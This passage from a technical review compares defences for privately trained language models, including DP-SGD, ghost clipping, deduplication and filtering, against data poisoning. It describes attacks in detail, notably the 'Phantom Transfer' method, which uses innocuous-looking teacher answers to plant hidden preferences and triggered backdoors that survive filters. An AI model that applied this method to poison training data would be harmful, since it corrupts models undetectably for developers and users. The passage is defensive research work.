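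*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, calls this trade-off unavoidable. The theorem supports that claim for this penalty, but not for every possible defence. Granziol also describes some of the networks as immune to poisoning, but testing a few triggers is not enough to show that. The tests did not include differential privacy or language models.

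### Layers and software that suit DP-SGD

Some network designs do not work with DP-SGD. Batch normalisation, common in image models, rescales each example using averages over the whole batch. One record therefore affects every other record's gradient, so clipping each gradient separately no longer limits that record's influence. Developers can instead normalise each example on its own, as most language models do.

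Memory is another obstacle to scale, because ordinary DP-SGD software stores a separate gradient for every example. Li and colleagues introduced "ghost clipping", which calculates the length of each gradient without storing it. For a typical layer, it needs only the inputs and the error signals. The method used about a third as much memory as Opacus, a standard library, and could train GPT-2 Large on a graphics card where Opacus ran out of memory even with a single example. Ghost clipping changes neither the privacy guarantee nor the noise, so a model trained with it should respond to poison as it would under ordinary DP-SGD.

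### More contributors and fewer duplicates

With more data, privacy protection harms a model's performance less, as McKenna and colleagues found for a trusted trainer. When participants do not trust the server, the formula from Allouah and colleagues implies that doubling the number of participants makes up for doubling the number of parameters. Adding participants does not reduce the errors that depend on the share of attackers, and a service open to everyone may also attract more attackers. In an experiment cited by Allouah and colleagues, on a phone keyboard's word predictor with 20,000 participants, two malicious phones planted a backdoor that worked 94% of the time, despite privacy noise and encryption that hid individual updates.

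Removing duplicates strengthens privacy for repeated text, because the differential privacy guarantee weakens with every extra copy. Exact copies are easy to find, but the same fact about a person can appear in many different sentences. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini consider sentence-level privacy insufficient unless the developer first removes all such repetition.

Deduplication also makes crude poisoning harder. It would have removed 99.9% of the poison in the attack that defeated clipping in Hong and colleagues' tests, but an attacker can respond by varying the poisoned examples.

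### Poison that filters cannot find

Filtering works when poison looks unusual. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) designed poison that looks like ordinary data. They told a "teacher" model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to 52,000 general instructions. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or that another model judged favourable to it. The remaining answers looked harmless. For example, when asked to explain what an API is, the teacher answered "A software intermediary."

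Other models fine-tuned on these answers still came to favour the target. Draganov and colleagues asked them 50 versions of questions such as "Name your favourite ..." and counted how often they named the target. The table shows results for GPT-4.1. The first column of results is for comparison and shows what happened when the researchers removed a random 10% of the data. The informed filter was a language model that knew the target and how the attack worked.

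| Target | Random removal | Informed filter | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |

The two main filters, keyword statistics and a language model judge, each flagged at most 6% of the poisoned answers, although the same kinds of filter caught all the poison in a dataset with a conventional trigger. Paraphrasing helped more, and a classifier trained on real examples of the poison stopped the attack in a smaller model when the target was Stalin, but no defence worked for every target. Draganov and colleagues also made a version of the attack in which mentioning Reagan triggered a preference for Catholicism, and it too survived filtering and paraphrasing.

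When the researchers trained Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on identical data, the attack worked for more of the 30 targets in larger models. Unlike in Souly and colleagues' experiments, success depended on the poison rate. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with twice as many of each. Clean text may dilute this kind of poison because it contains ordinary answers to ordinary questions, whereas it rarely contains a backdoor's trigger.

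The main datasets were entirely poisoned, which is realistic if a developer downloads a complete set of synthetic answers from one supplier, but not if the poison is in scattered posts on the web. Knowing where data came from is therefore useful even when the poison can't be detected in the text. A developer can limit how much comes from each supplier. If separate models are trained on different shares of the data and then vote, the developer can also put everything from one supplier into the same share, so that a malicious supplier controls only one model. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance checks with tests of the finished model. Direct questioning raised suspicion in every evaluation of a model poisoned with the simple version of the attack, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. It worked much less well on the version with a trigger.

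Draganov and colleagues did not test differential privacy. A differential privacy guarantee for single records would offer no formal protection against their attack, because thousands of records carry the same signal. If the guarantee covered all the data from one supplier, a small ε would limit the attack, but it would also keep the model from learning much from any one supplier.

### Which effects are proved, measured or unknown

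| Choice | Accuracy at scale | Privacy | Resistance to poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pretraining, private fine-tuning | Measured: large gain over private training from scratch; larger models usually but not always do better | Proved for the fine-tuning data; none for the pretraining data | Measured for small numbers of fine-tuning poisons; unknown for pretraining poison |
| Low-rank adapters | Measured: similar to full fine-tuning, better on some datasets | Proved: same guarantee; measured: often less leakage | Unknown |
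| Splitting and voting | Measured on small images: worse as shares shrink; unknown for large language models | Proved with noisy votes; none without noise | Proved for each answer, up to half the vote gap |
| Certified gradient training | Unknown for large models | None by itself | Proved for small networks |
| Penalty on input sensitivity | Proved in kernel regression: worse fit; measured: six points lower | Unknown | Measured: attack success fell from 82% to 7%, but rose to 71% with longer training |
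| Ghost clipping | Measured: larger models fit in memory | Proved: same guarantee as DP-SGD | Same as DP-SGD |
| More contributors | Proved: offsets privacy noise | Proved: allows a smaller ε for the same error | Proved: no help in the worst case if attackers keep the same share |
| Deduplication | Unknown under DP | Proved: stronger limit for repeated text | Unknown against varied poison |
| Filtering | Unknown under DP | None by itself | Measured: catches obvious poison, misses Phantom Transfer |
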